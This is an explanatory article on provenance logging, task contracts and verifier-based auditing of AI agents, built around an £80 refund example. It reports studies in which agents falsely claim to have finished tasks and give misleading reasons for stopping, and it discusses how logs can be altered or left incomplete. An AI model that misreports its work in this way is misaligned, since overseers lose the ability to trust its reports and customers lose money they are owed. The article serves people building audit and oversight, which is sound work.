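# Provenance logging and verifier-based auditing of AI task execution

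## What an auditable record of AI work contains

Provenance logging and verifier-based auditing are two connected ways to find out whether an AI agent did the work it was given. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools, for example to read a database, call a payment service or send an email. Provenance is a record of what something came from, the steps that produced it and who carried them out. A verifier is a program, model or person, other than the agent itself, that checks the agent's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the general principle behind both, auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during the run and after it.

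An auditable record is needed because the most convenient account of an agent's work is its own closing message, which can be wrong. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", where an agent reports that it finished a task but the system it acted on shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the card, but the database has no record of it.

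Advani examined 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that a program scores by comparing the final state of the environment with the expected one. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. False claims of success ended 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, compared with 3% of failed telecom runs, where a simulated user could check the state independently. Most runs succeeded, and 616 of all runs, about 6%, ended with a false claim of success. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents handle email, payments and shopping. They reported success in 75.8% of the failed AppWorld runs where they wrote an explicit status.

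These rates will not transfer exactly to current systems. The AppWorld runs come from models of GPT-4o's generation, and the tau2-bench labels were assigned by pattern-matching the closing message (a human reading of 200 cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels). The finding about the kind of error is more likely to hold. People notice a crash or a refusal, but a false success leaves the order open and the customer satisfied until the damage appears elsewhere.

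### Claim, verdict, state and completion

Suppose a shop charges a customer's card £80 twice for one order, and she complains. The shop tells an AI agent to refund the duplicate £80 by 17:00 on Friday, under version 3 of its refund policy. On Friday afternoon the agent reports that it has made the refund. An auditor who saw none of this must later establish whether it did.

"Done" could refer to any of four things. The first is the agent's claim, a sentence the agent produced. The second is the state of the system it acted on, in this case the payment service's record of the two charges. The third is the verdict, the verifier's recorded decision of pass, fail or undetermined. The fourth is real-world completion, which means that the task has served its purpose, in this case that the customer has her £80 back, regardless of the verdict.

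Agents can report a task complete when it isn't, even when nothing in the system is broken. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents built on seven models to copy a file to a named site in a live storage service within 30 seconds. A separate program checked the target site every three seconds until the deadline. In 56 trials without any injected fault, the file missed the deadline 23 times, and the agents reported completion in 21 of those 23.

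Twenty of the 21 false reports came after the agent had checked something. Six agents read an empty target and reported success. Five took the accepted transfer job as proof that the data had arrived, and four read the size of the parent directory instead of the file. In another five cases, the file arrived late. So an accepted call is no evidence that the request was carried out, and the agent's own check is weak evidence. *From Language to Action* (2026) found the same gap in robots controlled by language models. It compared the models' assessments of what they had achieved with the state of the simulated world, and every model that failed at all also counted successes that had not happened.

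A verdict can also fail to match the actual state. In a false pass, the verifier passes work that does not meet the contract, and in a false rejection, it rejects work that does. If the shop's verifier accepts a "request received" reply from the payment service as proof, it may pass a refund that the service later declines. If it checks the wrong account, it may reject a refund that went through. When the evidence is missing or unreadable, the correct verdict is undetermined. Orzechowski and colleagues call this verdict NotDetermined and never count a failed reading as success.

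The gap between state and completion is the least visible of these, since no check inside the system can close it. The payment service may show that £80 was sent on time to a card the customer cancelled last month. A check may also test too little. The file-copying test compared only the number of bytes at the target site, so a corrupted file of the right length would have passed.

### Four records and the questions they answer

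An auditor who wants to take these apart needs four records.

| Record | What it holds | The auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| Task contract | What must be true for the task to count as done, by when and within what limits, fixed before work starts | What did the institution ask for? |
| Attempts | Every identified try at the task, kept whether it succeeds or fails | What did the agent do? |
| Verdicts | Each decision of pass, fail or undetermined, with the evidence behind it | Who decided that the work was done, and on what grounds? |
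| Output lineage | The links from an output back to the inputs, steps and earlier outputs it depends on | What does the result rest on? |

A predicate is a true-or-false condition in the contract that a verifier can check against evidence. A trace is the recorded sequence of an attempt's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results.

A gap in any of the four leaves a particular question unanswered, so one large log to be sorted out later is not a substitute, however much else it records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that the agent changed the content and got a person's approval on the second try. From the log alone, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from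 a retry that worked around the rule.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule can only be decided with a certain field, such as "who approved this", and none of the recorded steps that could bear on the rule contains that field, then compliance is undecidable from the record, however many other events the log holds. The proof is almost trivial, but it means in practice that somebody has to work out which questions an auditor will ask before choosing what to record.

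They list five such questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether anyone can trust the evidence. The last question has no record of its own because it applies to the records that answer the other four, and its answer depends largely on who wrote each record. Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this point central in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Checking a claim about an agent first requires naming the policy, the scope, the records that would settle the claim, and the writer of each record.

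A constructed case in the same paper shows why it matters who writes a log entry. An agent's log is signed, and each entry contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the one before. The log passes verification and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, lists four. Signatures protect the entries in a log but cannot reveal that an entry was never written. The gateway's record doesn't establish that the agent sent the fourth email, since a person may have sent it from the same account. Zhao and colleagues therefore leave the verdict on that email undecidable until another record identifies the sender. In the refund case, the payment service's own entry is better evidence than the agent's note about it because the agent could not have written the service's entry.

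Besides records, an institution needs procedures for deciding what to do when the rules change or people disagree. Change control covers who may alter a contract, how they record the change, and how it affects work already done. An appeal is a request for someone else to reconsider a verdict. Escalation passes an unresolved decision to a person with the authority to make it.

### Logs, provenance and audits

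People often use "log" and "provenance" as if they meant the same thing. A log lists what happened, usually in order. In an append-only log, anyone with access may add entries, but nobody may change or remove them. Provenance also records what depended on what. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source research assistant, reduces provenance to where any file an agent produces came from and whether someone could obtain it again.

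Suppose the shop's log shows that the agent opened the customer's complaint, then the order, then the refund policy, and then called the payment service with the figure 80. The log doesn't show whether the 80 came from the order or from the customer's email, which would matter if the customer had mistyped the amount. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the field (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does not treat sequence in time as a relation between steps, because one step following another does not establish that either depends on the other.

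The survey also distinguishes what influenced an action from what supported it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and so can a false item in an agent's memory. An auditor needs to know both what influenced the decision and what supported it, to trace how an error came in and judge whether the decision is still justified. Most existing systems record much less than this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that work on provenance consists mostly of static logging, without the lineage needed to delete a bad item and undo its effects.

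An audit is a judgement that someone other than the people under examination has to make. The glossary entry *audit* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against set criteria. While a verifier checks a piece of work against its contract, an auditor may also assess how good the verifier was and whether the contract was the right one.

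Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that each decision should produce structured evidence designed for auditors, regulators and incident investigators, and objects to treating an audit trail as ordinary logging with a compliance label. A developer's debugging log can omit who approved a payment and still serve its purpose. Even a legal duty to keep logs, such as the one the EU's AI Act imposes for high-risk systems, does not by itself specify which records would settle a given question.

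Almost all of the techniques behind an auditable record predate AI agents. In design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer set out in 1992, programmers state in advance what must be true after a routine runs. Service-level agreements separate a measurable promise from how it is measured and from the consequences of missing it. The WS-Agreement specification of 2007 already allowed terms that bind the customer as well as the provider, and it included a "not determined" status. Runtime verification checks a program against a specification while it runs. The PROV model, which the web standards body W3C recommended in 2013, provides the vocabulary for lineage: entities, the activities that use and generate them, and the agents responsible (which in PROV may be people or organisations). AI agents are new in that they choose their own steps and report on their own work in fluent prose.

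### Correct results and governed execution

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) argues that "task correctness and governed execution are different properties," so even a refund that reached the customer on time leaves something to audit. The paper defines governed execution as work whose "decisions, completion, and response to change" have inspectable support, and each of these three parts has its own test.

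Decision provenance identifies the authority and facts that governed an action, as distinct from material the agent merely encountered. Let *G* be the set of records that are in force, authoritative and applicable to the case, and *C* the set that the agent cites as governing its action. The citation is sound only if *C* ⊆ *G*, which excludes drafts and expired exceptions. If justifying the decision requires every record in *G*, the citation is complete only if *G* ⊆ *C* as well.

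Execution provenance links each obligation to evidence of completion. A task counts as complete only when an independent verifier accepts that the current evidence meets the task's definition of done, under the policies and facts that apply at that time. The verifier takes the agent's statement that it has finished as an input, but never as sufficient proof. Failed attempts stay in the history even when a later attempt succeeds.

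Change provenance is a record of which decisions, tasks, evidence and verdicts depend on a given version of a rule or fact. When a new version replaces that one, the institution can use the record to find the dependent work, mark it as stale and leave the rest alone.

So the £80 may arrive by Friday noon even if the execution was ungoverned. For example, the agent may have relied on an expired goodwill exception that happened to give the same answer as policy version 3, then closed the task with only its own claim that the work was done. Such breaches seem to be common. Advani reports that Cao and colleagues found breaches of procedure in 27 to 78% of the runs that an earlier customer-service benchmark had scored as successes.

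Relying on an expired exception for a single £80 refund quite possibly harms nobody, and a shop could reasonably decide that the paperwork costs more than it is worth. The case for keeping records gets stronger with more refunds and more time, because the exception and the policy will disagree in some later case, and an agent that still relies on the exception will get that one wrong. Auditors also cannot see directly that an outcome was correct and have to rely on evidence. Salas expects better models to make fewer such mistakes, but holds that a reviewer will still need to know which authority governed a decision, what proof was used to close the task and what a later amendment changed. That seems right for any institution accountable to others.

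An auditable record can still be wrong, because it holds what an institution has accepted, which may include a wrong fact or an incomplete policy. If a model misidentifies which policy applies, the system will preserve that choice, and a person still has to notice the error. Salas does not present governance as a way to reach the truth, and in Salas's own small test cases, governed and ungoverned workflows often reached the same outcome.

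## Task contracts: fixing in advance what counts as done

A verifier compares the work with the task contract, which an institution should settle before the agent starts. If people decide afterwards what a task required, they tend to fit the requirement to the result. For example, they might accept a £75 refund as close enough because that was the amount sent.

### The parts of a contract

Orzechowski and colleagues built the contracts in their file-copying experiment from five elements: a predicate about the state of the service, a start time, a deadline, the party responsible for the result, and a recovery policy. Filling in the predicate for a particular task fixes the targets and the expected values, which for the file copy were the target site and the file's original size.

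Specifying the target by its identifier mattered because some models gave the service a site's everyday name instead of the internal identifier it needed. The service accepted the call, but nothing changed at the target. A contract that also used the everyday name might not have exposed the mistake. The deadline is equally strict, so if the file arrives after 35 seconds instead of the permitted 30, the first attempt permanently counts as a failure and any later success counts only as recovery.

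The recovery policy depends on why the attempt failed. If the agent never made a valid request, it runs again with the correct identifier. If the request was valid but the service was slow, the system waits and checks again. If the evidence doesn't show which happened, the system escalates the case and checks once more. The study capped recovery at three rounds and 120 seconds.

These contracts describe a final state. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a broader "behavior contract", *b* = (*C*, *I*, *A*, *V*, *G*), which also covers how the agent reaches that state.

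| Part | Song's definition | Nearest element in Orzechowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *C*, context and preconditions | The caller's authority, the state of the session and the required sources of evidence | None |
| *I*, input domain | The request, event or delegated sub-task that triggers the work | The user's goal |
| *A*, acceptable outcomes | A class of valid resolutions, qualified abstentions or escalations, any of which satisfies the contract | The predicate, with its targets and values |
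| *V*, verdict | The procedure for grading the whole run, which combines program checks with model-graded rubrics | The verifier, a program that reads the service's state |
| *G*, operating envelope | Limits on time, tokens, tool calls and cost, plus absolute security prohibitions | The deadline |

The largest difference is in *A*. For Song, an agent satisfies its contract if it lacks evidence, says so, and declines to act. For Orzechowski and colleagues, even a well-judged refusal leaves the obligation unmet, because the file is still missing. A shop probably wants to record both results, since the agent may have been right to refuse even though the customer is still £80 short.

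Preconditions need care because a missing record can look like a negative answer. Song wrote a small capacity planner to show this. It had to place 600 kW of demand across two data centres, but one had only 400 kW free and the other had no record. A version with a common coding shortcut read the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kW. A version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the site with no record.

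The same problem arises with the refund. An agent that reads a timeout as "no earlier refund exists" may pay twice, so that condition should hold only if the payment service answered and listed none. Song's planner is ordinary code without a language model, and the paper reports no measurements of real agents, so the case for the broader contract rests on argument.

### The refund contract written out

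For the £80 refund, the record might look like this, with made-up identifiers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original request | "You've charged me twice for the same order. Please sort it out." |
| Author and approver | The payments team, using its duplicate-charge template; the refunds manager |
| Obligated party | The refund agent |
| Start and deadline | Friday 09:00 to Friday 17:00 |
| Preconditions | The payment service lists two completed charges of £80.00 for order 5127 and no refund; refund policy version 3 is in force |
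| Targets and values | Charge 5127-B; £80.00; the card that paid it |
| Predicate | At 17:00 the payment service shows exactly one refund for order 5127, for £80.00, against charge 5127-B, with status "completed"; no other account changed through the agent's access |
| Limits | The agent may read orders and charges and request one refund of £80.00; it may not issue credit or vouchers |
| Acceptable alternative | If the agent cannot read the payment service, it stops, names the missing record and passes the case to the refunds manager |
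| Recovery | If there was no valid request, confirm that no refund exists and start a new attempt; if the service accepted the request but has not completed it, wait and check again; otherwise, pass the case to the refunds manager |

Let *R* be the set of refunds for the order at 17:00, *r* its only member, and *X* the set of changes the agent made to other accounts. The predicate is then:

|*R*| = 1 ∧ amount(*r*) = £80.00 ∧ charge(*r*) = 5127-B ∧ status(*r*) = completed ∧ *X* = ∅

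The contract specifies "exactly one" because a duplicate can pass most other checks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested agents on 555 simulated business tasks, each with its own contract. In one run, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed. Only the check on the final state caught the error, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

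The same benchmark checks that records outside the task stay unchanged. Nobody else uses the database in a simulation, so the agent must have made any change. In a live shop, other accounts change every minute, so the refund contract prohibits only changes made to them through the agent's own access. Prohibitions alone aren't enough, because an agent can satisfy them by doing nothing. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems tested by Banerjee and colleagues respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met the whole contract in only 66.8%.

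The time at which a condition must hold also matters. Orzechowski and colleagues treat a contract as fulfilled if the condition is observed to be true at any point up to the deadline, which suits a file that stays where it is. But "exactly one refund" can be true at 15:00 and false at 16:00 if a retry issues a second refund, so that contract has to specify the moment when the condition must hold.

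All the conditions must hold. Banerjee and colleagues score each check *c* as 0 or 1 and multiply the scores, *Y* = ∏ *c*, so a single failure makes the result 0. A polite reply, for example, cannot make up for a missing payment. The product includes only the checks written into the contract, so a requirement left out of the contract cannot affect the result.

The refund contract also lets the agent choose its route, within limits. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) give a contract for paying an invoice that protects the amount, the currency and the link between invoice and payee, and accepts either of two payment routes. In a separate test, they let one saved solution stand in for each of 16 small tasks and replayed it on six versions of that task, 96 versions in all. The saved solutions failed on 32 versions that an approved backup route could still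 complete, and succeeded on 16 where the task itself had changed.

### From a request to a predicate

A program cannot check whether a request as vague as "please sort it out" has been fulfilled. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a three-stage process for engineering systems in which a language model extracts separate requirements from informal text, selects those that could be checked formally, and translates them into formal queries.

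The customer's email might yield four requirements: return the extra £80, do it soon, explain what happened, and don't let it happen again. The first becomes the predicate above. "Soon" becomes 17:00 on Friday, a deadline the shop chose and the customer might not have chosen. A program can check that the shop sent an email about the charge, but it can't easily check whether the email explains what happened. The contract leaves out "don't let it happen again" because no evidence available on Friday could show whether the shop had met that requirement. If the duplicate charge also caused an overdraft fee that the customer didn't mention, the contract won't cover the fee.

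The paper counts it as a success that the models reliably filter out unverifiable requirements, which is reasonable if the aim is a valid formal query. For an auditor, though, each dropped requirement is something the customer asked for and nobody will check, so the contract should keep the customer's original words. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores the user's raw text unchanged beside the frozen task and its acceptance criterion.

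Models can already do some of this translation. In a pilot by Orzechowski and colleagues, a model given one fixed prompt reconstructed the operator's contract for all 56 file-copying goals and all 56 deletion goals, which gives a 95% lower bound of 93.6% on the success rate for each task type. But the goals came from the study's own templates, so the model mainly had to recognise the template and extract the details. The pilot measured consistency on those goals, and the researchers treat free-form requests as a separate problem.

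Free-form requests allow more kinds of error. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) trains a model to write contracts for programming tasks, then validates and repairs them because they may omit or misrepresent requirements. The defects it looks for include vague clauses, such as one that demands a "correct result" without defining "correct", and clauses whose formal expression and plain-language description require different things. The mismatch is probably more dangerous, because a program will enforce something other than the description a manager approved.

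Comparing the contract's wording with the request's won't reliably catch such errors. Shahriyar and colleagues tested four embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Swapping the payee on an invoice changed these numbers less than adding a note did, and similarity thresholds let through 75 to 100% of the edits that changed the task.

A person therefore has to read the contract. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), human reviewers check that each contract is coherent, grounded in its source, observable from outside the program and open to different valid solutions. A shop could review a refund template this way once, then check only the details filled in for each case.

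### Who writes the contract and who sees it

In the file-copying study, an operator writes the contract from a template before the agent receives the goal. The operator may be a person or a management program, but never the agent that will do the work. One reason is that an agent that sets its own standard can set it low. Another is that even an agent that wouldn't do this could misunderstand the task, and the same mistake would then appear in both the contract and the work. For example, an agent that misread £80 as £8 would write a contract for £8, refund £8 and pass.

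Song has the business owner approve the intended behaviour and an engineering lead help write the evidence requirements. A program that tunes the agent may never change the criteria that score it. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) proposes a similar division for banks that check their credit-risk models. The contract restricts the agent to fixed records and named tools, and sets its output format, level of autonomy and budget. In the demonstration, the budget is 300 seconds, 16 tool calls and $5. The agent may propose findings but never approve or close them. The proposal is still a design, since no software enforces the contract and no agent has worked under it.

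A model can still draft a contract, provided that someone else confirms it. The agent can also read the contract, and doing so seems to help. Orzechowski and colleagues ran 56 trials with their original prompt and 56 on the same day with a prompt that added the exact target, the condition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until success or timeout.

| Outcome, out of 56 trials | Original prompt | Prompt with the contract |
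|---|---|---|
| Transfers to the wrong target | 10 | 0 |
| Transfers never made | 11 | 5 |
| Violations of the contract | 23 | 8 |
| Violations that the agent reported as complete | 23 | 6 |

The agents made far fewer mistakes, but in six of the eight violations that remained, they still reported the work as complete. An agent's own report was therefore not safe to rely on, even when the agent knew the exact terms. The longer prompt changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the contract's terms and how much from the instruction to keep checking.

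Showing the agent its contract is also fairer. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), which generates test tasks for agents, requires the instructions to state every condition that affects the score unless the agent can discover it in the files provided. It keeps the verifier's code and private tests hidden. By that standard, the shop should tell the agent about the rule against vouchers, or at least point it to the policy that contains the rule, before failing it for issuing one.

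### When the contract itself is wrong

Salas reports the clearest test of whether a contract works on cases its author did not write, and the contract failed. The completeness rule under test required the records to include certain classes of authority, and the system blocked any ruling on a case if one of them was missing.

In an earlier study on Salas's own examples, this kind of rule forced escalation in all 12 runs where a required authority was missing. The language model, Phi-4, had not proposed escalation in any of them. The rule raised no false alarms in 120 runs with complete records.

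For the transfer test (Study 6), separate model sessions assembled 30 synthetic packets of records. Two other sessions, without access to the contract, labeled each packet as complete or incomplete. They agreed on 26 of the 30, and an adjudicator settled the final labels. The contract blocked all 23 incomplete packets but also all seven complete ones, so its accuracy was 77%, the same as a rule that blocks everything.

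Salas then tested a repaired contract on a larger set of 40 packets, half of them complete. It blocked all 20 incomplete packets but admitted only three of the 20 complete ones, so the repair still failed. This was not a fresh test, because Salas had assembled the set after the original packets were exposed.

The evidence is limited because the reviewers were sessions of a language model, and human experts might have labelled some packets differently. It also covers only seven complete packets. A contract that would admit a third of all complete packets would still block all seven by chance about 6% of the time, but the result after the repair makes that explanation unlikely.

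The program had enforced its rule exactly, but as Salas writes, "Determinism makes a rule reproducible; it does not make the rule valid." The program can check whether the required labels are present, but the institution wants to know whether the records are sufficient for a decision. These two questions can have the same answer in every example if one person wrote both the examples and the rule. The answers can differ on other people's records, and the program then repeats the same error every time. For example, if the refund contract requires the status "completed" and another card network writes "settled", the verifier will reject every refund on that network.

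A team should test a task contract on other people's work, including plenty that ought to pass, because testing only bad work won't show whether the contract rejects too much. Banerjee and colleagues do a minimal version of this for every task by confirming that a reference solution can reach the required state from a fresh start. This check rules out contracts that nobody can satisfy, but not contracts that reject most valid solutions.

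### Splitting work until each part can be checked

For some tasks, nobody can write a usable predicate. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026) concludes that planning a task includes planning how to demonstrate that it is complete.

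When a task is split, the splitting must eventually stop, and the parts must together complete the original task. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a system for scientific discovery, gives a sufficient condition for stopping. Every task has a whole-number complexity rank of zero or more, and each split produces finitely many pieces, all ranked strictly lower than their parent. Splitting must then stop because the ranks cannot fall below zero. To ensure that the parts complete the original task, each split must store a merge rule that determines when accepted parts make an accepted whole.

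Every split also adds a place where work can go wrong. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently and with nothing to catch the errors, the whole task succeeds about 77% of the time. *Maestro Order* (2026) describes model-coordinating software that therefore splits a task only when it can check each piece. Otherwise, the software keeps the task whole and verifies the final result. For hard-to-check work, this is nearly the opposite of what Tomašev and colleagues advise.

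The main objection to contract-first decomposition is that it favours work that is easy to check. Tomašev and colleagues give "design a compelling logo" as an example of a highly subjective task. A delegator could split it into a file format, permitted colours, a minimum size and a delivery date, and verify every piece without judging whether the logo is compelling. Splitting the task doesn't make that judgement easier to verify, so the delegator must either keep splitting indefinitely or leave it out.

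The proposal responds to this objection by letting the delegator assign parts of a task to people, and it expects subjective work to need human judgement and repeated feedback. The objection still has force in practice. Automated checks cost less than expert time, so an institution short of money will be tempted to delegate what it can test and redefine the job to exclude the rest. Song concedes that open-ended creative work may not benefit from contracts of this kind. None of these papers measures how strong the temptation is.

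A contract can at least list an uncheckable requirement on its own line and name the person who will judge it. For the refund, that line might be "the explanation to the customer is clear and accurate", and the refunds manager would read the email before closing the case.

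## Recording attempts and protecting the record

After the refund contract is settled, the shop hands the task to the agent. An auditor who reviews the refund in November can compare the work with the contract only if the shop recorded what the agent did that Friday. The auditor can put little trust in that comparison if someone could have changed the record since.

### What an attempt record holds

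Suppose the payment service rejects the agent's first refund request because the agent gave the order number, 5127, instead of the charge number, 5127-B. The agent confirms that no refund exists, then starts again with the right number and succeeds. The record of the first attempt might look like this, again with made-up details.

| Field | Entry | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Refund contract for order 5127, version 1, with a hash of its text | To know which terms applied |
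| Attempt | 5127-R1; no earlier attempt | To separate this try from the next one |
| Versions | Exact model release; agent software 2.1.0; refund prompt 12 | To tell whether an update brought in a fault |
| Rendered input | The full text that the model received | To see what the agent had to go on |
| Tool calls | Each call with its arguments and the full reply, including the request to refund £80.00 against "5127" | To see what the agent did and what came back |
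| Times | Start 14:40:02; end 14:40:31; a time for each call | To match the attempt with other systems' records |
| Cost | Six model calls, £0.04 | To check the budget and spot runaway retries |
| Ending | Failed: the service rejected the charge number and issued no refund | To know what state the next attempt started from |

To know what the model read, an auditor needs the rendered input as well as the prompt version, because a prompt is usually a template that software fills in for each case. If the software cut a long policy document short, the clause on duplicate charges may never have reached the model, and only the rendered input would show this. Replaying the attempt requires further records. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a company's design for verifying agents' actions, also keeps the tool definitions, the random seeds, a hash of the agent's memory and the outside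 replies that each step used.

The record should include what the agent read as well as what it changed. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents tasks in an isolated copy of GitLab, a service for storing code and tracking issues, and injected tool faults. In 318 of the 1,879 runs with known results, the agent left the right files and issues behind but did not meet the full requirements, so an auditor who inspected only those files and issues would have found nothing wrong. In 311 of the 318 runs, the agent had skipped required reading.

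A log that software writes only after each action gives no evidence that a policy check came first. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, therefore added a field in August to record when the software writes each entry. For high-risk systems, it requires two linked entries around any payment, one for the authorisation and one for the result. After a crash, an auditor who finds an authorisation without a matching result can tell that money may have moved.

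### Failed attempts and retries

An attempt that appears to fail may still have changed something. In one of Gupta's later experiments, the write goes through but the reply gets lost, so the agent sees an error for an action that succeeded. If a refund agent then tries again, the customer gets two refunds totalling £160. An auditor who has a record of only the second attempt sees a normal refund and cannot explain the first.

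Refused actions belong in the record too. Rhodes and Kang check that nothing changed after a refusal, which they can do only if the refusal has its own entry. If an organization discards failed attempts, an agent that passed on its fifth try looks the same as one that passed on its first.

Each retry needs a new identifier that points back to the previous attempt. If both refund attempts used 5127-R1, their tool calls would be mixed together in the record, and the auditor could not tell which attempt sent the wrong charge number or which model version made that attempt. The payment service may use a separate request key to recognise duplicates, and that key may have to stay the same across retries so that the service doesn't pay twice.

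Some attempts have no known outcome. Of Gupta's 1,944 planned runs, 61 stopped because the infrastructure failed and four ended ambiguously. Gupta recorded all 65 outcomes as unknown. For GPT-4.1, recovery advice appeared to beat a neutral reminder by 1.06 percentage points in the 188 pairs of runs with known results. Depending on what would have happened in the other 28 pairs, the difference across all 216 could be anywhere from −4.63 to +11.11 points. If the record left out the runs with unknown outcomes, a reader would see the small advantage but not this uncertainty.

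Sharif handles crashes less well. The permitted outcomes are success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated, and Sharif says the monitoring system should close the session as a failure when an agent crashes. If a refund went through just before the crash, that entry would be false. Recording the outcome as "unknown" would be safer until someone has checked the payment service.

### Who captured the entry

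Wang and colleagues classify each link in a provenance record by its origin. A link is "instrumented" if the surrounding software recorded it, "inferred" if a person or model judged it afterwards, and "declared" if the agent stated it about itself. In the refund case, the software's log entry showing that the agent called the payment service with the figure 80 is instrumented. An analyst's finding that the 80 came from the customer's email is inferred. The agent's note that it followed policy version 3 is declared, which Wang and colleagues consider the weakest kind of link.

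They also warn against inferring responsibility directly from the log. Software can record that one agent sent another a message, but not whether the outcome would have been different without it. To find that out, someone has to rerun the work without the message or test its effect another way.

Even an exact transcript of what the agent saw can mislead an auditor. In one of the faults Gupta describes, the agent receives a forged message that a verification succeeded, although none took place. The transcript would show a successful check, but the log kept by the program that carries out the tool calls would not. The auditor therefore needs the log to establish what happened and the transcript to establish what the agent had reason to believe.

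The recorder's independence from the agent also matters. Sharif lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own entries, but recommends a separate recorder once an authority has vouched for the agent's identity. The recorder can be a gateway between the agent and its tools, or a process that runs beside the agent and intercepts its calls. Sharif argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter entries. A separate recorder protects against a misbehaving agent, but less well against a company that runs both the agent and the recorder and wants to hide bad results.

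Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, accept that an agent's own records are useful for monitoring, but deny that those records alone can give an outside party proof the agent cannot later disown. Their design stores the records separately from the agent.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out reasoning before they act. Wang and colleagues treat this text as declared evidence, meaning the model's own account of its action, because nobody has observed the computation behind the output. The model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions. Wang and colleagues argue this point but do not test it.

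Gupta's runs are relevant, though they involve agents' closing explanations rather than their reasoning. When an agent tried to stop too early, it could get either a neutral invitation to continue or advice listing the unfinished steps. In 20 matched pairs, GPT-4o mini succeeded under the neutral policy and failed under the advice policy. In all 20 failed runs, the agent's closing explanation was that a rate limit, a temporary cap on requests, had kept it from finishing.

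The rate limits given as the reason for the failures were real, but they lasted only one or five seconds and did not explain the failures. After the advice arrived, every failing agent still had six tools and called none of them, while its counterpart finished under the same kind of limit. The advice to report incomplete work if a step stayed blocked may have caused the agents to stop, but Gupta could not isolate the cause.

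Reasoning is still worth keeping because it can give auditors leads. If the refund agent wrote that it was relying on the expired goodwill exception, the auditor should check whether it opened that document, and could rerun the step without it to see whether the refund changes. If the agent never mentioned the exception, the auditor still can't rule out that it affected the refund. Sharif's format holds only a hash of the reasoning, so the text itself must be stored elsewhere.

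### From a hash to an outside witness

Once the shop has captured the entries, it has to make later changes to them visible. The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of a text. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Reordering an entry's fields would also change its hash, so Sharif requires the software to put every entry into a standard form before hashing it.

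A separate hash beside each entry protects very little, since anyone who edits the entry can recompute its hash. A hash chain includes the previous hash in each calculation:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *record*ᵢ)

Each hash then depends on every entry before it. A reader can check this with a calculator, using a toy version of *H*. Each entry is a number made up of its time followed by its amount in pounds, and *H*(*h*, *r*) is the remainder after dividing 7*h* + *r* by 97, with *h*₀ = 0. The second refund attempt produces three entries.

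| Entry | *r* | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:01, gateway authorises £80 | 150180 | 150180 = 97 × 1548 + 24 | *h*₁ = 24 |
| 15:02, agent requests £80 | 150280 | 7 × 24 + 150280 = 97 × 1551 + 1 | *h*₂ = 1 |
| 15:03, payment service reports £80 refunded | 150380 | 7 × 1 + 150380 = 97 × 1550 + 37 | *h*₃ = 37 |

Suppose somebody changes the amount in the second entry to £75. The entry's number becomes 150275 and its hash should be 93, but the log still has 1, which reveals the edit. If the editor replaces the 1 with 93, the third entry's hash should become 2, but the log still has 37. Each repair moves the mismatch to the next entry.

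An operator who holds the only copy of the chain can change an entry and recompute every hash that follows. If the operator changes both amounts to £75 and recomputes both hashes, the chain reads 24, 93, 94, and every link is correct. SHA-256 would not prevent this, because the operator only has to run the ordinary calculation on the new text, not find two texts with the same hash. The chain does expose a careless edit, or one by someone who cannot change the later entries.

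A digital signature limits who can rebuild the chain without being detected. The signer has a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key's holder signed exactly this text. If the recorder signs the final hash, 37, a database administrator can still recompute the chain, but only someone with the private key can sign the new final hash.

The auditor also has to know who owns the public key. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), another proposed log format, puts the key in the same bundle as the log, and Stone concedes that nothing else confirms who owns it. A forger could therefore supply a new log, signature and key that all match.

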